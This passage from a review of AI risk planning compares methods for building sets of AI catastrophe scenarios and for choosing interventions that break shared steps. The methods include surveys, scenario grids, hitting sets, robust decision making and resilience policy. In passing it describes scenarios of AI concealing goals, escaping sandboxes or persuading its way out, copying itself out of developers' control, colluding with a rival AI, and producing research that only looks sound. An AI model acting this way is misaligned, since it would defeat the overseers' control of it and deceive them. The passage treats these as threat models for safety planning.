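The survey also gives Wei Dai's worry some support. The "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents thought it no more likely, and almost all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of its likelihood. Clarke and colleagues suggest this may be because other scenarios now seemed more likely to happen first. They also regretted the label, because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios and this is the one they think most people remember.

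These answers predate ChatGPT, and respondents were choosing among the five scenarios that earlier discussion had made prominent. The survey's authors also said they would do many things differently. Two newer surveys distinguish between kinds of danger, but neither repeats the 2020 question.

For the larger, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is much less severe than extinction. The categories also overlap, and some are closer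 to steps in a failure story than to whole stories. Competition between developers, for instance, was among the five most severe risks, and it appears in several of the stories already described. But when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their top three concerns, the answers varied as widely as in 2020. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

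The other is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which reports answers from 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Forty-three wanted the field to do more to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On balance they wanted slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people from a particular intellectual circle and promoted memos about human takeover beforehand. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos got attention, but accepted that the effect was real. Even so, people who had spent years on the misalignment story apparently thought the field had neglected another one.

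### How to make stories differ

The simplest method is to let people write whatever they like. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected short stories, known as vignettes, to explore how AI might develop. Free writing can produce ideas that nobody would have thought to put on a list of factors. One of Wei Dai's alternatives to Christiano's story starts from the idea that AIs, unlike people, might merge by becoming copies of one another. Companies run by merged AIs would avoid most coordination costs, so some country might let a single AI run its whole economy, and that AI later turns on everyone. In a second story Dai drew from the same idea, AIs with fixed values might find it easier to merge, so they would have a reason to lock in crude versions of human values before anyone had worked out better ones.

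How much the stories vary depends on who writes them, though. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys methods for thinking about AI's future and describes common problems with fiction. Fiction writers have to entertain, they prefer robots to algorithms because an audience can picture a robot, and nobody holds them accountable for misleading people about the future. Popular stories also crowd out subtler ones. A research group's vignettes avoid some of these problems, but the writers have mostly read the same books, which may make their stories similar.

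Building stories from a grid of uncertain factors forces writers away from their favourite assumptions. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in developing it, how secure and controllable it is, how much people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The office combined these into five scenarios that government departments can use to test policies. The office gives no probabilities, and it leaves out anything the British government might do so that departments can add their own measures.

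Two of the five scenarios describe a slowdown in AI progress, which neither *AI 2027* nor Plan A covers. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, and defences mostly keep up with attackers. "Open Frontier" has the same low score for capability, but many companies and countries have systems close to the best, and anyone can download models nearly as good as the private ones. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and the harm is serious. Slow progress therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and someone who varied only the speed of progress would have missed this.

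A grid can vary only the factors its makers chose, and they may assume that some of those factors move together. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally tie high capability to high use, although law, cost or public distrust could keep people from using a very capable system. Its five scenarios also have to serve every department, so not all of them are failure stories. Only "Take-Off" has AI systems that conceal goals they picked up in training.

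Adding factors soon produces more combinations than anyone can read. Looking at the factors one at a time avoids that, but it misses how they interact. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive late if alignment is hard and early if alignment is easy. General morphological analysis looks at whole combinations and removes those whose parts don't fit together. For an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, the Government Office for Science used five factors with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Checking each outcome against every other for consistency cut these to 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

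Kilian and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, in a study reviewed by Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios. They listed 14 factors with 47 possible values, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They then surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find the four scenarios that best matched the clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that the result is only as good as the experts' forecasts. This is a serious limitation for failure stories, because a route to failure that no expert expects won't form a cluster, however many combinations the study starts with, and a set of stories may be needed to catch exactly that kind of route.

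The rules for removing combinations can also hide assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published its rules in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, then discarded those containing pairs or triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One discarded pair had alignment unsolved and AI research not yet automated. CFG reasoned that AI would then be less capable, so misalignment would matter less. This is sensible if the danger is a sudden takeover, but it may also exclude slow declines, in which moderately capable systems do harm over many years. CFG accepted that powerful downloadable models might plausibly exist without large-scale misuse, but left out that combination because misuse was more relevant to policymakers.

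In role-play, people who want different things make the choices. Avin concluded that the field had too few realistic role-play exercises about AI, which led directly to the development of a game called Intelligence Rising. Players with opposing aims can surprise one another, as the officer playing the Americans surprised the planners before Midway, and can find moves that a single author would not have considered or would have rejected as unfair to the plot. The quality of a game depends heavily on the expertise of the players and the person running it, and gaps in what players know can derail it. Games probably also favour stories about decisions, because players have little to do when harm builds up without anyone choosing it.

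Large numbers of writers might produce more variety than a small team, but the disappointing entries for the AI Futures Project's prizes suggest that an open invitation doesn't guarantee it. Language models can quickly write a hundred stories about AI catastrophe, and some companies already save time by having a model draft narratives from planning workshop notes. But models are trained on the same famous stories that human writers know, and may repeat them with only superficial changes. Giving the model a different combination from a grid each time should help, though the stories would still miss whatever the grid leaves out.

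### Two stories without a takeover

Most of the stories so far end with AI systems or their owners in charge. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes the usual picture as decisive risk, in which an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes a permanent collapse. Climate change works in roughly this way, since no single emission does much harm.

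Her example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere. Convincing fakes have damaged public debate so badly that people can hardly reason together. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators, first to steal identities and later to build networks of hijacked devices that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments, including democratic ones, watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared on a large scale.

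AI ethicists have studied most of these problems for years, usually separately from extinction. Kasirzadeh connects them through the economic, political and military systems. A disturbance in one system spreads to the others, and feedback makes it larger. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken as the cycle repeats. At some threshold, a small disturbance is enough to change all the connected systems suddenly.

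None of this needs an AI with aims of its own. Criminals, governments and companies could do nearly all of it with systems that faithfully follow instructions. Adding this one story to the set is enough to show that some routes to catastrophe don't involve misaligned aims, so solving alignment would not block them all. Someone who compared only takeover stories might conclude that it would.

Jedlička objected that this scenario, among others, leaves out resistance. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk does zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, but the overall trend is towards greater fragility. She doesn't claim that this must happen, and a scenario only has to be possible to belong in a set of stories. But someone deciding how much effort to spend on it would need a reason to think that repairs will keep falling behind the damage.

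A polycrisis is a group of crises that interact and so do more harm together than they would separately. Suppose a cyberattack closes the banks during a food shortage, and fake videos have convinced half the country that the government is illegitimate. Officials might manage any one of these, but each makes the others harder to handle. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) has developed an account of AI catastrophe along these lines. His emphasis differs slightly from Kasirzadeh's, since crises can combine this way even if society has not been weakening for decades.

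Bales describes the two accounts as complementary. They use different framings and evidence, and he thinks this strengthens the case for taking the whole family of stories seriously. But because both belong to the same family, the second adds less variety than the first did. Ten versions of a cascading collapse would not make a set of stories much broader than one version would. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long review, has since used Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to organise its chapter on risks to society as a whole.

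### Why many stories tend to be shallow

The main objection to writing many stories is that they tend to be shallow. Each of Sotala's four examples is a single paragraph. The one about Google doesn't explain why competitors, courts or Google's own engineers, who might stop the sabotage, fail to notice it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Some conceptual highlights*, one participant conceded that useful countermeasures depend heavily on details. Regulation might help if many corporations started to run their daily business with early forms of AGI, but that assumes a specific scenario, and even then the rules would work only if many of the details were right.

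Five sketches of treaties would probably not have shown the AI Futures Project that it needed an early verification programme. When stories are shallow, a proposal may seem to work in all of them only because none has enough detail to show how it could fail.

The usual reply is that writers can sketch many stories before choosing which to develop. A sketch takes little work and can reveal a whole class of danger that the existing stories leave out. Based on their survey, Clarke and colleagues recommended both looking for new scenarios and working out the neglected ones in more detail. The Government Office for Science likewise offers its five scenarios as a common starting point and asks departments to write more specific stories for their own areas.

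CFG has gone furthest in combining breadth and depth. After choosing about ten outlines, it wrote them up year by year. Several stories share an opening and diverge at a later event, so the writers didn't have to work out the early years again for each one. Writing in detail also led to more variety. The first drafts assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, but outside experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long, wary standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. The project took about eight months of drafting and review and drew on some 20 outside experts, but it produced five families of stories for roughly the effort that a group like the AI Futures Project puts into one.

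A weakness of this reply is that most stories get rejected when they have the least detail. CFG threw out combinations after considering two or three answers at a time, and the Government Office for Science's experts voted on a shortlist before anyone had drafted the full narratives. Christiano's experience with the atom-by-atom simulation suggests that this is risky, since he found the workable version only by returning to a story he had already ruled out. Groups that start broad could guard against this by recording their rejected sketches and why they rejected them, then trying to repair a few before settling on the final set.

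## How to choose work that breaks steps many stories share

Once a group has finished a set of stories, it can choose what to work on by finding steps that several stories share and picking interventions that stop those steps. This takes a table and some arithmetic, and sometimes work on a single story turns out to be the better choice.

### Putting the stories in a table

The group first splits each story into steps, keeping only those the ending depends on, and then merges steps that appear in more than one story. Merging is hard because writers may describe the same event in different words or use the same word for different events. In Critch's Production Web, competition pushes firms to replace their human managers. In *AI 2027*, competition with China pushes OpenBrain to carry on with a system it has reason to distrust. If the group records both steps as "competition", a single measure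 will seem to address both. But a national law requiring human managers would do nothing about the Chinese rival, and a treaty on frontier research might leave ordinary firms free to automate until humans no longer control them.

It makes sense to treat two steps as the same only if one intervention could plausibly stop both. Without a rule like this, a writer can make any set of stories share a step by describing it vaguely enough. For example, "somebody builds very capable AI" is a step in nearly all the stories.

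The finished table has a row for each story, a column for each step, and a mark wherever a story contains a step. The group should also note under each column which stories would become more likely if somebody stopped that step, because the marks don't show this. For example, solving alignment would stop a step in many takeover stories, but, as *Misalignment or misuse?* argues, it would also give great power to whoever controls the aligned system.

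### The smallest set of steps

The group can now look for the smallest set of steps that includes at least one from every story. If it could stop all the steps in that set, it would stop every story in the table. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set, and finding the smallest one is the hitting set problem.

Safety engineers have used a version of this for decades. They draw a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a cellar floods if it rains heavily while the pump is broken or the power is out. Rain with a broken pump is one minimal cut set, and rain with a power cut is another. The failures in a minimal cut set together cause the accident, but would not if any one were missing. A failure story is roughly a cut set, with its steps as the failures. A hitting set for the cellar needs one failure from each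 pair, so it could be the rain alone, or the pump and the power. The rain alone is the smaller set, but the householder can't prevent rain, so they have to repair the pump and buy a generator.

Every story includes the step "Somebody builds very capable AI", so that step is a hitting set on its own. The AI Futures Project's Plan S is an attempt to stop it. People could in principle do that, but it would take enormous political effort and economic sacrifice. A group therefore has to estimate how much effort and sacrifice stopping each step would take, and look for the hitting set that requires the least in total, which may not be the one with the fewest steps.

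Each step added to the table doubles the number of possible sets. Twenty steps give about a million sets, which a laptop can check in moments, but a hundred steps would need a shortcut. The usual shortcut is the greedy method, which picks the step that appears in the most stories, crosses those stories out, and repeats with the rest. When costs differ, it picks the step that appears in the most remaining stories per unit of cost. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) gives this rule for hitting sets in general.

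The greedy method can miss the best answer. Suppose one step appears in Stories 1, 2 and 3, a second in Stories 4, 5 and 6, and a third in Stories 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks the third step first because it appears in the most stories, and then needs both of the others to reach Stories 3 and 6. It picks three steps when the first two would have covered all six stories.

But the greedy method can't miss by very much. *Approximation of Distances and Shortest Paths in the Broadcast Congest Clique* (2014), a paper about computer networks, gives a short proof. Suppose some three steps together touch all 20 stories. At least one of them must touch seven or more, and the greedy method's first choice touches at least as many, so at most 13 stories remain. The same three steps still touch all 13, so the next choice removes at least a third of those, leaving at most 8. Further choices leave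 at most 5, 3, 2, 1 and then 0, so the greedy method needs at most seven steps. In general, if N steps are enough to touch all n stories, at most n(1 − 1/N)^r stories remain after r greedy choices, and about N ln n choices are always enough to touch them all.

A similar limit applies when costs differ. *Verified Approximation Algorithms* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof of it for the equivalent set cover problem. If the most common step appears in d stories, the greedy method costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as much as the cheapest possible set, or about 2.9 times as much when d is 10. According to *Greedy Heuristics and Linear Relaxations for the Random Hitting Set Problem* (2023), this is essentially the best guarantee that any fast method can offer in the worst case.

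A group may have the resources to work on only a few steps, and will want them to cover as much of the risk as possible. It can then add up the probabilities of the stories each step affects, instead of counting the stories. If all the steps take equal resources, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total, by much the same argument.

These guarantees apply only to the table as written. With a few dozen stories, searching it is easy, and a group is much more likely to go wrong by merging steps badly or misjudging the probabilities.

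### When the narrower work wins

A hitting set can include steps that no one can stop. Suppose a group has five stories, any catastrophe would follow exactly one of them, and the group has estimated each story's share of the total risk. The numbers here are invented.

| Story | Share of the risk | Shared step it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | A |
| 2 | 0.25 | A |
| 3 | 0.20 | B |
| 4 | 0.15 | A |
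| 5 | 0.10 | B |

Each of the five stories includes step A or step B, so the two steps form a hitting set. The greedy method would select A first, since its three stories account for 0.70 of the risk. But if work on A has only a 20% chance of success, it removes 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 of the risk on average. Suppose another fix would stop only Story 1, which accounts for 0.30 of the risk, and has a 60% chance of success. It removes 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 on average, so the group should choose the narrower work.

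Work on step A addresses about 2.3 times as much of the risk as the narrow fix, but the narrow fix is three times as likely to succeed. Work on A would come out ahead only if its chance of success were above 26%. Few people planning research can tell a 20% chance of success from a 26% one, so the group shouldn't put much trust in this ranking. Cost could also reverse it. If the narrow fix costs twice as much as work on A, it removes only 0.09 for the same money, while work on A removes 0.14.

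Suppose the group can do both the narrow fix and the work on A. Their benefits overlap because either might stop Story 1. Once the group has counted the narrow fix, the expected risk left in the stories containing A is 0.52, so a 20% chance of stopping A removes about 0.10 more. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, they remove about 0.28 together, less than the 0.32 from adding their separate values. Work on B with the same 20% chance would remove only 0.06 more, so A is still the better second choice.

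### Blocked stories that find another route

The figures so far assume that stopping a step prevents catastrophe. If half the stories blocked at A reach catastrophe another way, work on A removes only 0.07 of the risk. If the same is true of half the stories blocked by the narrow fix, that fix removes 0.09 and stays ahead. Work on A would move ahead only if the narrow fix were easier to get around.

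For example, a better sandbox doesn't stop developers from releasing the AI themselves, which Sotala gives as one alternative to an escape. Someone who counted every story with an escape would overestimate how much the sandbox helps.

The danger that blocking one step will just lead to another route is greatest when a person or AI system is looking for one. A power-seeking AI that can't hack its way out will try persuasion, whereas nobody is looking for another way to cause an accident. The Production Web falls in between. Nobody in it is trying to end human control, but if one firm holds back, its competitors take its place.

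Curing one disease saves fewer people than its death toll suggests, because some of those patients would soon have died of something else. Doctors call this problem competing risks. Shares of the risk can mislead in the same way. When stories are mutually exclusive, each catastrophe is counted under whichever story happens first, and the table doesn't show whether another would have happened a year later. If respondents to the 2020 survey lowered their estimates for the "Superintelligence" scenario because other disasters seemed likely to come first, preventing those disasters would restore some of the probability they subtracted.

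The best check is probably to remove a step from the story and write the next few paragraphs without it, as the AI Futures Project does for each step it hopes to stop. If the story still ends in catastrophe, the new version becomes another row in the table. This is slow. A writer who has become fond of an intervention may also not try hard to defeat it, so someone else should write those paragraphs.

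### Robust bottlenecks

A table contains only the stories that somebody has thought of, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth has an argument for working on shared problems that also applies to stories missing from it. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he asks what someone should have done in 1940 to build a solid-state amplifier, a device that strengthens an electrical signal without vacuum tubes. Nobody had built one. The theories of the time didn't work, early attempts had failed, and nobody knew which assumption was to blame, so any single plan would probably have failed too.

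Wentworth suggests drawing up several plans and looking for problems that hold up most of them, which he calls robust bottlenecks. In his example, an inventor would need to make prototypes quickly, including from strange materials, and to see the electric fields and charges inside them, whatever the right design was. After an odd result, the inventor would also need to find out what had to be controlled to reproduce it. This work might have drawn attention to the purity of the silicon and the surfaces where different materials meet, both of which turned out to be crucial. Wentworth chose the example knowing how it ended, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it.

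He restated the idea in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He argues that a problem that recurs across the plans someone has thought of is more likely to recur in the plans they haven't thought of, including the one that events follow. Similarly, if eight of the first ten balls drawn from a bag are red, most of the rest are probably red too. But a person's plans aren't random draws. If a writer assumes in all their plans that AI will progress quickly, a problem may recur only because of that assumption. Recurrence is much better evidence when the stories come from different people or different methods.

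Wentworth is also writing about plans for success, and his argument about recurrence applies to both plans and failure stories. But stopping any one step stops a failure story, so a group that breaks a shared step might prevent several catastrophes at once. A plan needs all its steps, so an inventor who solves a shared bottleneck may still have no amplifier because other bottlenecks remain.

The bottleneck he has chosen to work on is abstraction. He wants to know which features of the world many different minds would come to use as concepts, and how to find those concepts inside a trained network. Anyone who hopes to read an AI's concepts and write a goal in terms of them needs to know this, and so does anyone working on a mathematical theory of agents. For example, defining something that copies itself requires saying what counts as a copy. The problem is closely related to the one that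 made Christiano's third algorithm fail, in which the AI had a good model of the world with no link to human ideas.

As evidence that the bottleneck is real, Wentworth says that Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, arrived at the same group of problems from different directions. Wentworth himself had planned to align AI with human values directly, but came to think it would probably be better to aim for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction. His research agenda hardly changed. That is some evidence for his method, though he is judging for himself whether the old work still fits the new plan, and researchers who read one another's work may converge for other reasons.

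In 2025 he retold the argument as a story about seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. While one of them, Alice, works out the main route, another plans the stretch from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, but that plan becomes useless when Alice picks a highway further inland. Another buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The most thoughtful friend notices that only a couple of easy roads cross the mountains just north of Los Angeles, and plans the way to the hotel from both.

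One commenter objected that many fields have no Alice, since medicine, mechanical engineering, computer chess and AI mostly advance through small improvements to separate parts. Wentworth replied that those fields have already solved their big central problems, and the small ones remain. He is certain that alignment will go through at least one more upheaval before superintelligence arrives. The commenter doubted that researchers would need a new approach before they could hand the work over to AI, and thought careful use of present methods might bring the risk from a handover to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%. Wentworth thought that nobody could make the handover safely without first solving the central problem, because AIs would produce research that looked good but wasn't, as in Greenblatt's "Slopolis". They didn't settle the disagreement.

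Another reader defended planning only for the inland highway if Alice is 65% likely to choose it, and accepting the risk of wasting the effort. Wentworth agreed that this is fine for someone who knows enough to say 65%, but said his advice is for people who don't even know what the main options are. This makes his position quite compatible with the worked example. A group that trusts its shares can multiply them by the chances of success and take the larger number, as it did with the fix for Story 1. Recurrence becomes more useful when the group doesn't trust its shares. The respondents to the 2020 survey seem closer to this second case, since they had little confidence in their own probabilities.

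Several commenters argued that the field may gain from having many people work on narrow problems, even if most of that work comes to nothing, because nobody could have picked out the useful piece in advance. Wentworth answered that people can often predict which work will be worthless, and that generality is the main test he knows. Another commenter worried that if everyone took this advice, too many people would do the same generally useful work.

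### Testing a plan against many futures

Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to results. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for these situations. The method starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. The people responsible for the plan change it, and the analysts test it again.

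Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 25-year plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 of the futures.

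The analysts varied six uncertain factors and found that costs were high only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change harmed imported water supplies more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan did reasonably well. In fault-tree terms, these three conditions form a cut set, which the analysts found by computation, without anyone writing a story first.

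The cheapest improvement was to keep the plan but compare expected supply with expected demand every five years, and act if the gap was too large. That alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also recycled more water and stored more for dry years from the start, which cut them to 25. Doing everything on the list would have removed nearly all the failures, but the agency judged that too difficult.

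A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't have a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts chose which futures to include. The method is more useful for finding out what a disagreement depends on. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal insurance against terrorism, RAND varied 17 assumptions to see whether the insurance would save taxpayers money. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Two government agencies had concluded that the insurance would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion under almost any other assumption about Congress.

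Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done. For the five invented stories, a group could compare work on Step A with the fix for Story 1 in three futures.

| Future | Risk removed by work on A | Risk removed by the fix for Story 1 | Regret, work on A | Regret, fix for Story 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shares are right and blocked stories stay blocked | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
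| Story 1 has only 0.10 of the risk and Story 2 has 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Half the stories blocked at A find another route | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0 |

A cautious group might choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. That is the fix for Story 1, whose worst regret is 0.08, compared with 0.11 for work on A. But if nobody had thought of the last row, the same rule would have chosen work on A, whose worst regret would have been 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the fix. Another common rule is to set a tolerable regret, say 0.05, and choose the option that stays below it in the most futures. Here both options stay below 0.05 in two of the three futures, so they tie. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the case for rules of this second kind, which aim for a good enough result across many futures, and uses arguments from decision theory and voting theory to choose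 among versions of them.

Neither rule settles the choice, but the exercise shows what the group needs to find out. The fix for Story 1 falls behind work on A if Story 1 has less than about 23% of the risk and the stories containing A still have 70% between them. Work on A does badly if failure can easily happen without A. The group could spend a month investigating whether these conditions hold before committing to years of work.

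### Robust decision making and AI

The water agency had a computer model that turned assumptions about rainfall into costs, but AI researchers have no comparable model for catastrophe. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), comprehensive AI risk modelling is still at an early stage, and researchers often build scenarios separately from estimating probabilities. A group could use its story set as a crude substitute, as in the regret table, but every number would come from somebody's judgement.

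Most uses of robust decision making in AI policy are therefore still proposals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends it because AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and barely cover what everyone should do if prevention fails. Mengesha suggests a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in each scenario and what would trigger those actions. Officials could then look for gaps, such as an emergency in which no one has planned to act. Mengesha thinks current policies don't cover some scenarios, such as one in which an AI copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

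RAND has applied some of the same thinking to artificial general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for a range of futures and to decide in advance what would make them revise their plans. One suggested trigger is AI automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers are like the water agency's five-yearly check, which did more than any other single change to rescue its plan. But the agency could see a shortage coming and could still act once it had begun. In Bostrom's story the AI behaves better and better until it is too late to act, and in Christiano's 2021 story the machines control the sensors. A plan that depends on noticing trouble would fail in both, so a group planning to rely on triggers should first check how many of its stories include any warning.

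*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a numerical test, though it deals with less extreme harms. For political manipulation, the researchers took three short stories set about five years in the future and 31 possible measures that members of the public had suggested, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. Those measures can make more than two billion combinations, so the researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising ones. A language model rewrote the stories as if a given combination were in force. A model trained to match ratings from the public then scored how severe the harm now seemed and how many people it affected. The search balanced the improvement, the researchers' own estimates of cost, and how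 much the public wanted each measure.

When all three counted equally, the search chose a few cheap and popular measures, but it chose many different ones when reducing harm counted most. Unlike crossing out a step, rewriting the whole story can reveal another route to the same harm, though nothing in particular leads the language model to include one. The scores also reflect how harmful the story seems to a reader, so a measure could score well by making the story sound better. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm, and they offer the results as a way to decide which policies deserve a closer look.

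## The case for resilience, portfolios and success stories instead

Finding a step that many failure stories share is worthwhile only if the stories are some guide to what will happen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that they are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a powerful general technology like electricity, whose effects arrive slowly because people and organisations adapt slowly. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's capacity to keep working through a shock. A resilient society would suffer less from an AI disaster even if nobody had foreseen how it would start.

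### Limiting harm whatever its route

Narayanan and Kapoor expect three groups of measures to help however AI develops, and call them "no regret" policies. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers and international cooperation. The third includes early warning systems, defences against known dangers, compulsory reporting of accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

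Narayanan and Kapoor also favour some measures that could backfire, though they would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments could promote competition, encourage the release of open models (which anyone can download), and have several regulators instead of one. These measures would spread power more widely and give defenders good tools, but they might also make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

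Their later essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, makes more specific proposals. Against cyberattacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for finding flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Screening and tracking work equally well whether an attacker gets instructions from an AI or a library, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

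Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would make society rely on a single barrier, even though it would stop a step shared by every failure story in which dangerous AI reaches many hands. If someone steals a model, or training becomes much cheaper, that barrier fails and society will have neglected its other defences. Nonproliferation also concentrates the market, so more products are built on the same model and share its flaws. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason.

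The history of computer security is their main evidence that resilience can work. Software that finds flaws automatically has outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The authors admit that the early years of the internet were rough, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Their example is encouraging about attacks that society can survive and learn from, but it is weak evidence about an attack that leaves nobody to make repairs.

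### Why they won't write the scenarios

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every probability given for AI catastrophe is somebody's personal judgement, because there is neither a useful record of past cases, as insurers have for car accidents, nor a precise model, as poker players have for calculating odds. They also think that nobody can reliably predict what a policy will do. Restricting AI, for example, might make a catastrophe more likely.

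They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They would rather governments fund similar research on AI than restrict people's freedom based on an assumption that many reasonable people reject.

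*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI through 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found it surprisingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the effects on society, which Kokotajlo conceded. The *AI 2027* team has pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045, but they decline because they think people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures.

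This is a stronger objection to forecasts than to failure stories, which only have to be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that policymakers should prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong, which is very close to looking for a robust intervention. Anyone applying this test has to imagine worlds in which the assumptions are wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they warn that open models could go badly if superintelligence arrives. They are comparing two stories, though they tell neither in detail.

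*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the category of speculative risk is incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree about its probability too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In early March 2020, some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required several unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks that being very unsure about a danger is a poor reason to act as though it doesn't exist.

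It also argues that resilience works against ordinary enemies. A good password will stop most criminals, but not a national intelligence agency that has singled someone out. Defence is even harder if the defending AI systems are misaligned. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to defend them from each other, and the two AIs make a deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily answer this last objection without relying on their prediction that AI won't become that capable. But the objection applies to only some stories. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, criminals hijack household devices and small laboratories design pathogens, but nothing in it is cleverer than the people trying to stop these attacks. Better-protected power grids and tighter control of laboratory materials would address such threats directly. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations,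 makes a similar case in *Building global resilience to AI risks*, calling resilience "threat-agnostic" and a backup in case prevention fails. Many of the measures would also help in a pandemic or after a nuclear war.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan say they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure how close it is to automating AI research, and they include alignment in a "broad portfolio of defenses". They call resilience the most neglected part of that portfolio, but that may soon change. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation says OpenAI's early team expected success to depend primarily on alignment, which it now considers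 "only one part of the puzzle".

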